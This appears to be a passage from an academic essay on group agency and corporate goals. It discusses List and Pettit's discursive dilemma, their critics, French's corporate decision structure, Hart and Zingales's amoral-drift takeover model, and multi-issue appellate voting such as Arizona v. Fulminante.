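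Pettit argues against Hobbes that a single representative is usually consistent enough for a group to act on what he says, but an assembly's majority decisions may not be. Because of the discursive dilemma, members who have promised to follow the majority may find that they have promised to do incompatible things. List and Pettit add, based on their theorem, that no equally simple rule for deciding one question at a time is a satisfactory replacement for majority voting.

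The group then has to correct its own views, sometimes by giving up one that most of its members hold. In his 2003 essay, Pettit describes this as imposing the discipline of reason on the group rather than on each member separately. He calls groups that do this "social integrates" and argues that they are subjects with intentions. In their later book, he and List conclude that such a group has to "develop a mind of its own".

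Townsend uses Pettit's distinction between rationality and reasoning to explain why correcting an inconsistency may require a mind. A simple animal is rational if its make-up keeps its beliefs mostly true and consistent, but it can't do anything to improve them. A person can also ask whether two of her beliefs conflict, and then revise one of them. A committee that mechanically applies the premise-based procedure resembles the animal, because its design keeps it consistent. A committee that takes a straw vote, finds a contradiction and debates which vote to reverse is more like the person. Each member's own views were consistent from the start, so the contradiction they corrected was only in the group's views.

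This seems to be Pettit's best argument, though it covers fewer groups than his conclusion suggests. Hobbes's theory still works for a group with one permanent spokesperson, and for an assembly whose majority votes happen to be consistent with one another. A follower of Hobbes could also propose that the members authorise a chairman to resolve any inconsistencies. Pettit could reply that a chairman who has to start from the members' votes, and justify his changes to them, isn't simply speaking for himself.

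### Members who vote strategically

List and Pettit accept that an agent's beliefs should generally fit the facts, be consistent with one another, and guide its actions. Moen argues that procedures for keeping a group's beliefs consistent can make those beliefs less accurate. As the contract case showed, a member who dislikes a conclusion may try to block it by voting against a premise he believes.

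Moen's example is a political party with three members. They vote on whether greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming, whether the party should support cutting emissions if they do, and whether the party should support the cuts. All three believe that emissions cause warming, but two oppose the cuts and vote against the scientific claim so that the party will oppose the cuts too. The party now officially denies something that every member believes and all the evidence supports.

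An outsider who took the intentional stance towards the party would have predicted the opposite, but someone who knew what each member wanted and how the party counted votes could have predicted the result. Moen concludes that we understand such groups better as collections of agents. He thinks that if this happens often, calling the group an agent as well is redundant.

This example supports Moen less well than the contract case, where a single false vote reverses the verdict. Here, the two opponents already outvote their colleague on the second question, so the party would reject the cuts even if everyone voted honestly. Their false vote only protects them if somebody changes sides.

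List and Pettit answer that a well-designed organisation should be incentive compatible, meaning that honest voting is in each member's interest. One way is to choose a procedure under which members cannot gain by voting dishonestly, but List and Pettit admit this works only in lucky cases, where the questions that matter to members are independent of one another. The other way is to change what members care about. People who want their colleagues' esteem might come to think in terms of "we", and care more about the group having good reasons than about getting the conclusion they favour.

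Moen objects that this makes group agency depend on idealised people, although List and Pettit want their theory to work for people who act strategically when it suits them. The objection is partly fair. How often colleagues develop such an attitude is an empirical question, and List and Pettit admit that it is hard to see how to bring it about.

Another possible reply is that individuals also believe what suits them. Moen imagines Linda, who dismisses climate science because she doesn't want to consume less, but is still an agent. He answers that the party's false belief comes from its members' strategies, whereas Linda's doesn't come from smaller agents inside her trying to outmanoeuvre one another.

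But Moen's argument starts from interpretivism, which makes agency depend on how well we can predict something from the outside. On that view, it should not matter whether smaller agents caused the mistake. He can therefore claim only that groups have an extra source of error, which makes the intentional stance less reliable for them than for individuals.

The party is also more predictable than Moen suggests. Someone who has read its resolutions can expect it to oppose a carbon tax and to choose candidates who do the same. Its belief about the climate is false, but on List's functional view it still counts as a belief because it guides what the party does.

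Moen's objection challenges the word "agent" but does not weaken the claim that a group's judgements can diverge from its members'. His example is an extreme case, since the party rejects a claim that all its members believe. The example does not show goals diverging, because the majority of the party gets the policy it wants.

### Redundancy, translation and fiction

The 2012 symposium in *Episteme* raised the objection that List and Pettit's realism may be as redundant as Hobbes's. If, as holistic supervenience implies, the three workers' views on the premises and their voting rule together settle what the company decides, we don't need any further fact about the company's mind. Their views on the purchase alone don't settle the decision, but that may only mean we need more information about the workers.

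List and Pettit can reply that the extra information is often impossible to get. In a passage Spiegel quotes, they call their arguments for the group's autonomy epistemological, meaning that the arguments concern what we can know or predict. They argue that the difficulty of predicting a group from its members justifies describing the group in its own terms, just as the difficulty of predicting a person from her neurons justifies talking about her beliefs.

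Many combinations of opinions can also produce the same group view. The workers' company would refuse the guard if two workers thought the danger trivial, or if two thought the guard useless. A salesman deciding whether to call again next week may need to know only that the company refused.

This reply makes redundancy a matter of degree. We can easily do without the group's point of view when there are three workers and three premises, but hardly anyone could when there are thousands of employees and decisions depend on what long-retired people once thought. This is slightly awkward for List and Pettit, because their simplest proofs of divergence involve groups so small that we have little need to talk about a group mind.

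In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), Kirk Ludwig tries to explain why a corporation seems to be an agent in addition to its members, though he thinks it is not. He starts from a fact that seems to favour List and Pettit. The people in a corporation's posts are replaced over time, but the corporation carries on, apparently with goals and beliefs that are not theirs.

Ludwig explains this with the idea of a status function, a function that something has because people collectively accept that it does. A banknote works as money for this reason. He defines a status role as a status function that a person carries out partly through her own intentional actions. On this account, when a company's treasurer signs a lease, she is the one who acts, and other people accept that the signature of whoever holds her post commits the company. When she leaves, her successor takes over the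 post and the lease. We need not suppose that the company is a second agent to explain how the role outlasts her.

A realist could accept this account of the signature and still ask why successive treasurers lease buildings instead of buying them. The answer may be a policy that the board adopted years ago, which the company's officers follow and adjust when rents rise. That policy functions much like a goal. A full translation into talk about individuals would have to include the policy, the posts and the rules for changing them, so it would describe the same organisation that List calls an agent.

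If Ludwig is right, we should say that the treasurer's post requires her to pursue something she doesn't want, rather than that the company wants something she doesn't. This changes how we describe a divergence of goals, but she still signs the lease, and what she does at work still differs from what she would choose for herself.

Pettit defends a strong form of realism about group agents in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014). He rejects the views that talk of group agents is a metaphor, that the agency really belongs to individuals, and that a theory of the social world can do without group agents.

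Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts that group agency may be a useful fiction but argues that the individuals are the real agents, because we can explain what groups do by studying how their members interact. Pettit (2023), writing in the same journal that month, still defends group agency and counts the states that rule over us as group agents.

### Who makes the group an agent?

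Pettit says group agents are "made, not born", and Townsend asks who makes them. If a group becomes an agent by reasoning, and only an agent can reason, then it seems the group must already be an agent before it can become one.

Townsend illustrates the problem with a television station that asks three viewers whether it should show Olympic diving in place of one of two programmes, *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Two viewers say yes, but two want to keep *Game of Thrones* and two want to keep *Mad Men*. These answers are as inconsistent as the judges' answers in the contract case, yet we would not call the viewers irrational as a group, because they simply disagree. The judges' inconsistent majorities therefore seem to be a problem for the court only if the court is already an agent.

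Pettit can answer that the judges have a joint intention, which the viewers lack. Each judge intends that they will fulfil a purpose together and intends to do her part. Each forms these intentions because she believes the others have similar ones, and they are all aware of this. A joint intention consists entirely of individuals' attitudes, so it doesn't presuppose a group agent. But it gives each judge a reason to care about the inconsistency, because the court can't act on contradictory decisions. Townsend accepts that this may explain why the judges feel pressure to resolve the conflict.

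Townsend thinks Pettit has more trouble explaining how the members respond to it. Pettit says that they act jointly to set up common goals, a shared body of judgements and procedures for developing both. Townsend objects that members can't intend, as individuals, to make the group reason, because this requires them to serve as parts of the group's machinery. He compares this with a man who hopes to discover by accident that his partner is having an affair. The man can't intend to do this, because a discovery he tried to make wouldn't be an accident.

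The comparison isn't very convincing. A club's founders can intend to write a constitution, vote under it, and reconsider votes that conflict. None of these intentions is self-defeating, and the founders can act on them before the club exists as an agent. It is harder to say when their reasoning becomes the club's, but a gradual process can have a clear result even if nobody can say exactly when it was complete.

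Townsend tentatively suggests that a group may become an agent partly because other people recognise it as one. He bases this on Robert Brandom's interpretation of Hegel, in which being a rational agent is a status that depends on a community. The idea fits companies well, because banks, courts and customers treat a company as a single party and hold it to its earlier promises, so some of the pressure to be consistent comes from outside.

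The charge of circularity is about how group agents come to exist, not whether their views can differ from their members' views. Townsend accepts that Pettit's procedures can make a group's judgements consistent, and that the group may then hold views that many or even all of its members reject.

### What happens to the members' own agency

The other critics think List and Pettit claim too much for groups, but Rovane (2014) thinks they don't take their realism about group agents far enough. They treat human beings as natural persons, each a single agent from the start, and she argues that this doesn't fit with that realism.

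In her view, the rational unity that makes someone a single agent always comes from effort and will, not from nature. People can achieve it within a whole human life, within part of a life, or across a group. When a group achieves it, its members typically can't also achieve it across their whole lives, though they can within parts of them.

Suppose a loan officer spends her days working out how to get more people to borrow from her bank and her evenings campaigning against household debt. Most of us would say she is one person whose job conflicts with her principles. Rovane's view suggests that her work belongs to one agent, the bank, and her campaigning to another, and that no single agent is responsible for both.

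This objection affects the claim that the bank's goals differ from its members' goals, because that claim assumes that the members are whole agents with goals of their own. If Rovane is right, some of the conflict is inside the loan officer, between the part of her life in which she thinks for the bank and the rest of it. The conflict remains, but we can no longer describe it simply as one between a group and its members.

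List and Pettit can reply that most members don't give up this much of themselves. The outvoted judge still believes the defendant isn't liable, and may write a dissent. The invoice clerk can do the job without adopting the company's point of view. Moen's strategic voters also suggest that members remain agents themselves, since they pursue their own ends even when they take part in the group's decisions.

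Moen thinks the members of a group act too independently for the group to be an agent, while Rovane thinks that when a group really is an agent, its members are not fully independent. They can hardly both be right about the same group. A coalition cabinet probably fits Moen's description better, and a strict monastery Rovane's.

The disagreement is also partly about which groups to call agents. Rovane contrasts genuine group agency with the political associations that the philosophers Rousseau and Rawls described, in which individuals remain separate agents. She puts List and Pettit's political cases in the same category as those associations. List and Pettit could accept that her account fits some very tightly organised groups and still use "group agent" for looser ones, where comparing the group with its members makes more sense.

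### Synchronised individuals

Spiegel thinks we can explain what groups do without supposing that group agents exist. She draws on the anthropologist and developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello, who argues that human cooperation evolved in two stages. Early humans first became able to pursue a common goal with partners they knew, for example by each taking a role in an antelope hunt. About 150,000 years ago, as groups grew larger, people also became able to cooperate with strangers by following the norms of a shared culture.

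When chimpanzees hunt monkeys, by contrast, each tries to catch the prey for itself. On Spiegel's interpretation, humans cooperate by synchronising their intentions, and Tomasello's references to a "we" or a "plural agent" are only a convenient way to describe what individuals do.

The first of her two main points against the case for realism is that a simpler description doesn't show that something exists. The laws of thermodynamics describe a gas more simply than statistical mechanics does, but physicists can derive those laws from the behaviour of the particles. In the same way, she expects researchers to get better at describing what groups do in terms of individuals, even if the descriptions are very complicated.

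But physicists explain temperature by the motion of particles without concluding that temperature isn't real. So even a complete explanation of a company in terms of its employees would not show that the company isn't an agent. It might show only how the employees together form one. Spiegel's objection is more effective against the claim that group agents are indispensable. If we can explain everything a company does without treating it as an agent, List's first premise fails. How much this matters again depends on whether "indispensable" means needed in principle or only in practice.

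Spiegel's second point concerns the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes produce an inconsistent result. She thinks we should then say that the attempt to form a group intention has failed, or look for less demanding conditions on the voting procedure. List and Pettit instead introduce a group mind, and compare its relation to the members with that of a person's mind to the brain. Spiegel objects that we already have reasons to believe in people's minds, whereas List and Pettit still need to prove that group minds exist.

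She is right that the comparison can't prove List and Pettit's conclusion. But they don't need a group mind to resemble a human mind closely, because their minimal definition of an agent fits even the simple robot. The idea that the group has failed to form also doesn't fit a court that resolves the conflict, issues a judgment and has officials enforce it.

Spiegel allows that members may accept a result even if they disagree with it. On her account, they need to be unanimous only in wanting to belong to the group, and an aggregation rule can determine the rest. She could therefore describe the workers as three synchronised individuals who carry out a decision that each of them opposes. This avoids calling the company an agent, but the group's decision still differs from what every member thinks the group should do. The example of Tomasello's antelope hunters does little to explain such a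 case, because the hunters start out wanting the same thing.

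## How an organisation's structure separates its goals from its members' interests

The theorem does not cover goals that nobody votes on. These goals can differ from what the members want even when no vote is inconsistent, so the explanation has to come from how the company organises its people.

### French's decision structure

The philosopher Peter French looked for such an explanation three decades before List and Pettit's book. In "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979), he argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts. One is a chart of posts and levels, which sets out who reports to whom and who may decide what. The other is a set of rules for telling when a decision by the people in those posts counts as the corporation's own. They include its established policies and procedures such as a board vote.

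Suppose a ferry company's policy is to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable supplier, and its purchasing manager may sign contracts up to a certain value. When she signs with that supplier, the company buys the fuel for a reason of its own, even though she may not care about the price and may have signed only to clear her desk. If she signs with her brother-in-law's firm at a higher price, her position still gives her the authority, but the policy doesn't support the purchase. We can then say that she used the company's power for her own purpose.

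French asked whether talk of a corporation's intentions is "only a shorthand way" of describing the intentions of people such as its directors. The structure he describes gives him grounds to say no, because the reason for buying cheap fuel is in the policy, which could remain in place even if the manager and all the directors had stopped caring about the price. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* disputes French's further step from intentions to moral responsibility, noting that a chess computer also has intentions in this thin sense. A company could have goals of its own even if that objection is right.

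Some critics also object that a company's official chart seldom shows how it really makes decisions. For example, the finance director may settle most questions informally. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit says that French's structure corresponds broadly to what he and List call an organisational structure, but Pettit's test doesn't need a chart. He asks how the group would adjust its views and plans if circumstances changed. A settled habit of deferring to the finance director affects the answer, so it belongs to the structure even if nobody has written it down.

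Lawyers face a related problem, because what they call a company is partly a creation of statute. Micheler and Chim (2025), in *Real Entity Theory Without Metaphysics*, distinguish the organisation, a social entity with autonomous structures, from the company, which is a legal vehicle. A ferry business can pass from one company to another and keep its crews, routes and habits. The charter belongs to the company, but most of what French and Pettit describe belongs to the organisation. The goals set out in the charter may differ from those the organisation's habits serve.

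### Purposes written into charters

A charter can let people who have left or died go on setting a company's goal. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) imagine a founder who is about to sell her company and wants it to stay clean under its new owners, even at some cost in profit. She could write the clean choice into the charter, but she would have to foresee situations she can hardly describe, and a court might not enforce the charter if enough later shareholders wanted to change it.

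She could write a looser mission statement instead. But American courts rarely overrule directors' business judgements, so shareholders would find it hard to win a case against directors who ignored the mission. For the same reason, Hart and Zingales doubt the prospects of the benefit corporation, a legal form that requires managers to pursue some benefit to society as well as profit.

The founder may do better if she can choose the people too. The board of a charitable foundation often appoints its own successors. Hart and Zingales think this usually keeps the foundation working towards its founder's goals, though they mention the Ford Foundation as an exception. The arrangement is riskier for a business, because the board may be incompetent and nobody can remove it.

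A written purpose does little to separate a company's goal from its members' goals unless somebody in the company has the job of applying it and members who object can't easily replace that person. Pettit makes only the weaker claim that bodies such as companies and churches exist to act for certain purposes, which may be fixed or may change over time.

### Posts that outlast their holders

Pettit also requires that a group agent be able to update its attitudes "robustly over changes in or of its personnel". The group's way of working has to continue when its people change their minds or are replaced.

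Suppose the purchasing manager comes to believe the company should buy cleaner fuel. The old policy still applies, her budget is based on the cheaper fuel, and her superior will compare her costs with last year's. She can argue for a new policy, but until she wins she will keep buying fuel she would rather not buy. If she resigns, the company will advertise the same job, and people who would hate it are less likely to apply.

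In a review of List and Pettit's book, the philosopher Raimo Tuomela distinguishes between acting privately, where a person asks "What should I do?", and acting as a member of a group, where the person asks "What should we do as a group?" At work, the manager has to answer the second question, and her answer may differ from the one she would give at home. Tuomela stresses that List and Pettit don't use this distinction. They start from individuals with ordinary attitudes of their own, whereas he thinks some attitudes make sense only for somebody acting as a member.

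### Dividing the work

Large organisations often split a job into so many pieces that few people see the whole. On Pettit's account, members need only assume that their group has fairly reliable procedures and that they contribute in some measure to what it does. They don't have to understand how it works. Someone who would refuse to carry out a whole plan might well carry out one part of it without objecting, though Pettit doesn't draw this conclusion himself.

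Paskalev suggests that everyone sometimes acts slightly against their principles for a company, a family or a nation, without being forced, because the departure is small and somebody else would do the same anyway.

Small departures can add up. Suppose the safety margin of a toy depends on five departments in turn, and each decides that it can manage with 10% less. The margin falls to 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of what it was. Perhaps nobody in the company would have approved a cut of 41%, but each department approved only its own 10%. The company now sells a toy that its members would judge unsafe if they saw all the figures together. This alone doesn't show that the company has a goal its members reject, since it may have made a mistake that it would correct if it found out.

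### The authorised voice and its promises

On Pettit's account, when the voice that a company's members have authorised says that the company intends something, that statement creates the intention. This affects what the company can promise.

A person who merely reports an intention and then doesn't act on it can excuse herself by saying that she misread her own mind or that she has since changed it. In Pettit's terms, avowing the intention gives up the first excuse, and pledging it gives up both. A company can't say that its spokesperson misread its mind, because the spokesperson's words determined what its attitude was. Anything it says about its attitudes is therefore at least an avowal. It can also pledge an intention when the benefit of having others rely on it is large enough to keep the company from reconsidering.

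A pledge can keep a company's intentions fixed while its members' wishes change. Suppose the ferry company promises an island council a winter service for fifteen years in return for a new pier. By the tenth year, every director who supported the deal has left, and their successors all wish the company could stop. It still sails in January because it gave its word and wants people to trust it next time. Unlike an individual who regrets her own promise, these directors have to keep one that other people made.

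Pettit thinks a group can't pledge its beliefs or desires in this way, because those have to respond to things outside its control. The company could therefore come to believe that the winter service is a waste of money and still intend to run it. He discusses pledges mainly to explain how companies win the trust of creditors, customers and workers. He doesn't discuss their side effect, which is the gap that opens between the company and its later members.

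A company's spokesperson can't settle all of its goals. Suppose a chief executive announces that safety comes first, while the depots go on rewarding speed. Pettit's account of the spokesperson suggests that the company's goal is safety, but List's functional definition suggests that it is speed, because that is what guides the depots. The functional definition seems to fit this case better. Pettit himself derives the spokesperson's authority from the members' willingness to act on what the spokesperson says, and this company's members don't act on the chief executive's announcement.

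### Rewards for playing a role

On Pettit's account, members can serve a group's goal even if they dislike it. They must go along intentionally, but not necessarily willingly. He illustrates this weaker kind of intention with a mountaineer who knows that climbing may damage her health, and regrets this, but climbs anyway. Similarly, a salesman can knowingly help his company sell something he wishes nobody would buy.

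Pay makes this kind of participation dependable by giving the salesman a private reason to do what his role requires, so the company doesn't have to convince him that its goal is good. Hart and Zingales mention that a founder who wants later managers to pursue profit can tie their pay closely to it. She could also have the company borrow heavily, which pushes managers to pursue profit even if they aren't greedy, because the company has to pay the interest.

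Rewards can even produce behaviour that nobody wanted. A call centre that pays its staff per completed call will get short calls, although the staff, directors and customers would all prefer longer ones that solved the problem. The short calls may be the company's goal or only a flaw in its pay scheme, but List and Pettit's argument doesn't depend on cases like this.

### Three standards for a well-designed group

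List and Pettit devote the second part of their book to how people should design a group agent. They propose that it should acquire true information, make it worthwhile for members to do their part, and leave members in control of their own affairs. Failing each standard separates the group's goals from its members' interests in a different way.

List and Pettit show that, under suitable conditions, a group can improve its information by consulting more members, breaking a question into parts, and giving the parts to different people. Suppose each of eleven members has a 60% chance of being right about a technical question, and their errors are independent. A majority will then be right about 75% of the time. But if three of the members are specialists, each with an 80% chance of being right, a majority of those three will be right about 90% of the time. So the group does better by leaving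 the question to the specialists, as long as their answer reaches whoever has to act on it.

A warning from an organisation's members may not reach the top. If it has to pass through four levels of management, and each level passes on 80% of such warnings, only about 41% get there. The company will then often judge a machine safe when the people who work on it know that it isn't. This difference in judgement can quickly lead the company to act against its members' welfare.

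The standard of incentive compatibility deals with members who gain by working against the group. False votes are one case, but people can also conceal what they know. Two depot managers each have staff to spare and must decide whether to admit it. Suppose they score as follows, with the north manager's score first:

| | South admits it | South hides it |
|---|---|---|
| North admits it | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
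| North hides it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each manager scores one point more by hiding the spare staff, whatever the other does, so both hide them and score 2 each instead of 3. The company concludes that it has no spare staff, though neither manager believes this about his own depot. If the managers cared about their combined score instead, each would do better by being honest, because honesty raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other is honest and from 4 to 5 if he isn't. List and Pettit hope for this kind of change in members' attitudes.

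The control standard is meant to protect members from the group. Each member should have some questions on which the group must accept his or her answer. A company fails this standard if, for example, it can decide where a nurse lives or order her to give up her religion. In such a case, what the group does conflicts with the member's freedom, and often with her welfare.

List and Pettit show that a group can meet this standard under certain conditions, and a small example shows why it needs them. A shop has two workers, and each has the right to decide whether he works on Sundays. Both want the shop to open on Sundays, but each wants the other to work. The shop must either respect both refusals and stay closed, which neither worker wants, or open and overrule one of them about his own Sunday.

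Paskalev finds this the least satisfying part of the book. He says people have applauded the idea of a protected private sphere since at least 1789, but have often been unable to tell from it where the boundary lies.

Good information and sound incentives make a group better at pursuing whatever goals it has, but they don't bring those goals closer to its members' goals. A company that knows its market and pays its salesmen well can sell many products that the salesmen would rather people didn't buy. Only the control standard limits what the group may do to its members, and it doesn't protect outsiders.

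### Whether the standards favour equal firms

Kwok and Li (2026) extend the theory in a way that might narrow these gaps. In *Group Agency and Egalitarian Corporate Structure*, published in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, they combine List and Pettit's standards with findings from sociology and organisational studies. They argue that the connection between being a good corporate agent and having an egalitarian structure is "non-contingent", meaning it doesn't merely happen to hold in some firms. An early conference version, *Theorizing the Good Group Agency* (2024), stated more simply that a good corporate agent should be structurally egalitarian.

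Each standard could support this. Workers who fear their superiors tend to withhold bad news. People who share in a firm's profits and decisions have less to gain from working against it, and people with a vote can use that vote to defend their own affairs.

But "non-contingent" is a strong word for a conclusion that rests partly on evidence about existing firms, since other firms might work differently. The argument would be safest if the control standard itself required equality, but a hierarchical firm could leave its workers a large private sphere and still give them no say in what the firm does.

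The standard of good information also gives mixed support, because a firm may make better judgements by leaving some questions to a few specialists. Kwok and Li could answer that specialists need not rank above their colleagues. A firm could let its electricians make the final decisions on wiring while paying everyone the same and letting everyone vote on the budget.

Equality wouldn't close every gap. The three workers in the safety guard example had equal votes, and their company still overruled them all. An egalitarian structure seems more likely to help with gaps in goals and welfare, which often depend on who has power, than with gaps in judgement that arise from the logic of voting.

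### Managers who serve themselves

Many economists and lawyers give a simpler explanation, that companies depart from their owners' wishes because managers look after themselves. In their "agency theory", an "agent" is somebody who acts on another's behalf, as managers do for shareholders. Yan notes that the theory treats the company as a nexus of contracts, and that lawmakers influenced by it have concentrated on making managers accountable to shareholders. If a company is only a set of contracts, it has no goal of its own, so a manager who neglects the shareholders' goal must be pursuing his own or somebody else's.

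This describes some cases well. A chief executive who buys a rival firm because he wants to run something bigger is like the purchasing manager who favoured her brother-in-law. But it doesn't fit the ferry company's winter service well, because none of the directors gains personally by continuing it and all of them would like to stop.

One way to tell whether a goal belongs to the company or its chief executive is to consider what would happen if someone else took over. If a more modest successor stops buying rivals, the goal was probably the predecessor's, but it may be the company's if the buying continues under three successors. This test can mislead because a badly designed bonus will give every successor the same personal reason to keep buying.

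A company's response to its managers' selfish conduct helps show whether that conduct has become part of its goal. Suppose an insurer's board discovers that its managers are earning their bonuses by selling people policies they don't need. If the board changes the bonuses, the sales were a fault in the company's pursuit of its goal. If it raises the sales targets and promotes the people who are best at meeting them, the company has started to pursue these sales as conditions change, as List's definition of a goal requires. The managers may be just as selfish in both cases, but in the second the company uses their selfishness to pursue its goal.

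Managers' justifications can also obscure the difference. Hart and Zingales admit that a board allowed to weigh ethical concerns might use them as cover for its own interests. Managers may instead appeal to a duty to shareholders. Martin Shkreli, then chief executive of the drug company Turing, was criticised for raising the price of Daraprim fifty-fold. According to a news report that Hart and Zingales quote, he said that Delaware law required him to maximise his shareholders' returns. They think he was wrong about the law and could easily have refused to raise the price. We can't tell from a manager's appeal to duty whether the duty motivated him, but a company whose managers all sincerely believed in such a duty would behave as if profit were its only goal.

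Some corporate law scholars, including Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout, think managers should serve the corporate entity itself rather than its shareholders' wealth. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* reports that they defend this partly as the better long-term strategy for the corporation. List and Pettit's theory doesn't settle whether managers should do this, because it implies that the corporation may have goals but not that anyone ought to serve them.

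### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales describe how a company can do what its shareholders oppose even if its managers are honest. They are answering the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970 that executives should generally make as much money as possible for the owners, within the law and ethical custom. His advice makes sense if the owners can then use the money to undo any harm, but Hart and Zingales are interested in cases where they can't. For example, a shareholder who worries about mass shootings may do less good by spending her dividends on gun control than by getting the company to stop selling high-capacity magazines.

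Suppose a cleaner process would cost a company 100 in profit and spare outsiders damage worth 150:

| | Profit | Damage to outsiders | Profit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Dirty | 300 | 150 | 150 |

The company has 100 shareholders with one share each. In the model, each gives some weight, between 0 and 1, to damage for which she feels responsible. A vote matters only when it decides the result, so she votes as if hers will. The clean process costs her 1 in profit, and her share of the damage is 1.5, so she votes for the clean process if 1.5 times her weight is more than 1, or her weight is above two thirds. If every shareholder's weight is above two thirds, the vote is unanimous and each share is worth 2. In Hart and Zingales's own example, the choice is between a profit of 100 with no damage and a profit of 150 with damage of 60, and a shareholder votes for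 the clean option only if her weight is above five sixths.

Now a bidder who cares only about money offers to buy any share for 2.50. He adds that if he gets more than half the shares, he will force out the remaining shareholders at 2.20. If a shareholder sells and the bid fails, she has 2.50 and can buy her share back for 2. If the bid succeeds, she has 2.50 instead of 2.20. So she gains at least 0.30 by selling, whatever the others do.

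Her conscience counts against selling only in proportion to the chance that her sale decides the outcome, which happens if exactly 50 of the other 99 shareholders sell. Even if each of them decided by tossing a coin, that chance would be only about 8%. Eight per cent of 1.5 is 0.12, which is less than 0.30, so she sells, and so does everyone else. The bidder pays 250 for a company that will earn him 300, and he chooses the dirty process. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift.

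The bid works much better because shareholders who hold out get a lower price. If they also received 2.50, a shareholder who expected the bid to succeed would lose nothing by refusing, and even a faint sense of responsibility could be enough to stop her from accepting. Delaware court decisions have made such two-price offers difficult, if not impossible. Many companies also have "poison pills", takeover defences that effectively force a bidder to win a shareholder vote. Hart and Zingales therefore call the unrestricted takeover market "a thing of the past" in the United States.

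The result also depends on the kind of conscience shareholders have. Hart and Zingales consider people who follow Kant's rule of acting only as they could want everyone to act. With the figures above, such a shareholder would compare the 0.50 that everyone gains by selling with 1.5 times the weight she gives to the damage. She would refuse to sell if that weight were above one third. All 100 shareholders here give it more weight than that, so none would sell.

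By the end, each shareholder has 2.50 instead of 2, and in the model, she feels no lasting guilt. The outsiders bear the damage. Hart and Zingales say that companies should maximise shareholder "welfare", by which they mean everything that shareholders want from the company, including less pollution in places where they don't live. So the drift separates the company's goals from its shareholders' goals for it, but it needn't make the shareholders themselves worse off.

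### A group agent or a market effect?

The takeover itself is a market effect. The shareholders can act as a group by voting, and they would have rejected the bid if they had voted on it. The bidder avoids a vote by making the offer to each of them separately, and their sales add up to a result that none of them chose, much as wheat traders set a price. Afterwards the company belongs to one person who wants money, so its goal matches its owner's. If the bidder is a company, the buyer is a group agent, but the bid still succeeds because the sellers decide separately.

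Across many companies, however, takeovers can favour dirty companies over clean ones, because a bidder can profit by buying a clean company and making it dirty but not by buying a dirty one and cleaning it up. In the example, a well-meaning buyer would have to pay 300 for a company that would earn only 200 once it was clean. Hart and Zingales also consider a shareholder who feels guilty about damage that she merely fails to prevent. With these figures, even she would need to own more than two thirds of the shares before buying the rest to clean the company up.

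They conclude that, without restrictions, public companies will give much less weight to the harm they do than private companies will. So the model, unlike the theorem, gives a reason to expect companies to favour profit over their members' other aims. But the model is an addition to List and Pettit's theory and doesn't depend on companies being agents.

Hart and Zingales think a milder drift may continue without takeovers, because many boards and fund managers believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, a belief Hart and Zingales consider mistaken. This belief matters more than it used to, because institutions' share of publicly traded stock rose from 16% when Friedman wrote to 60% by 2017, while households' share fell from 80% to 27%. A pension fund's managers might vote for the dirty process because they think they must, even if most of the savers would vote against it. The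 fund has a standing purpose and posts that outlast their holders, and it speaks for the savers, so here it makes sense to say that a group agent is pursuing a goal its members don't share.

American rules on shareholder votes have made this gap harder to close. In 1951, a federal court let the bus company Greyhound refuse to hold a shareholder vote on desegregating its buses, ruling that this wasn't a proper subject for shareholders. Regulators later made an exception for questions of significant public policy, but companies and shareholders still fight in court over how far it extends. Hart and Zingales want directors and funds to ask their investors about such questions directly, which they think is now cheap and quick.

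Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, report that shareholders have since become dramatically more engaged on environmental and social issues, sometimes supporting actions that may lower a company's market value. That is hard to explain if shareholders care only about money. But the funds' goals may still differ from those of their savers. Hart and Zingales noted in 2017 that some institutions surveyed their investors on these issues, but most set the goals themselves. A fund can therefore also be greener than the people whose money it manages.

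## Court votes, experiments and surveys on group judgement

Real judges have divided in the same way as the imaginary judges in the contract case. Appellate courts are a good place to look for the discursive dilemma because several judges decide each case together, often have to answer more than one legal question, and publish their reasons as well as their votes.

### Two ways for a court to count votes

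Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, asked how well a group of judges can meet standards that we normally apply to one judge. Consistency from case to case is easy, because if the same case came up twice and every judge voted the same way both times, the court would reach the same result. Coherence, or how well a court's decisions fit together as a body of law, is harder, because even if every judge works at it, they may disagree about what makes the law coherent.

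In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) then examined cases in which voting on the issues and voting on the outcome favour different parties, a conflict they called the doctrinal paradox. They thought neither method was always better, but they disliked that somebody might win or lose a case because of a method the judges had never deliberately chosen.

They suggested a "metavote". When the paradox arises, the judges would discuss which method suits the case and then vote on that. They would consider, among other things, whether the outcome or the reasons matter more, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences are. But the judges would already know which party each method favours, so a judge who wants the defendant to win could vote for the method that favours the defendant.

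### A confession in prison

In 1982 someone murdered Oreste Fulminante's eleven-year-old stepdaughter in Arizona. Fulminante later went to prison in New York for a firearms offence and there befriended Anthony Sarivola, a paid FBI informant posing as an organised-crime figure. Sarivola said other prisoners were treating Fulminante roughly because of a rumour that he had killed a child, and offered to protect him if he told the truth. Fulminante confessed, and after his release he confessed again to Sarivola's future wife.

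An Arizona jury heard both confessions and convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to death. The Arizona Supreme Court eventually ordered a new trial without the first confession, and the state appealed. The decision in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991) depended on three questions:

1. Did Sarivola's offer make the first confession a coerced one?
2. Does the harmless-error rule apply to coerced confessions? Under this rule, a conviction can stand despite a mistake at the trial if the prosecution shows beyond reasonable doubt that the mistake made no difference.
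3. If the rule applies, was the mistake harmless here?

Fulminante should get a new trial if the confession was coerced and either the rule doesn't apply or the mistake wasn't harmless. The justices answered as follows:

| | Coerced? | Does the rule apply? | Harmless here? | New trial, on the justice's own reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | yes |
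| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | no |
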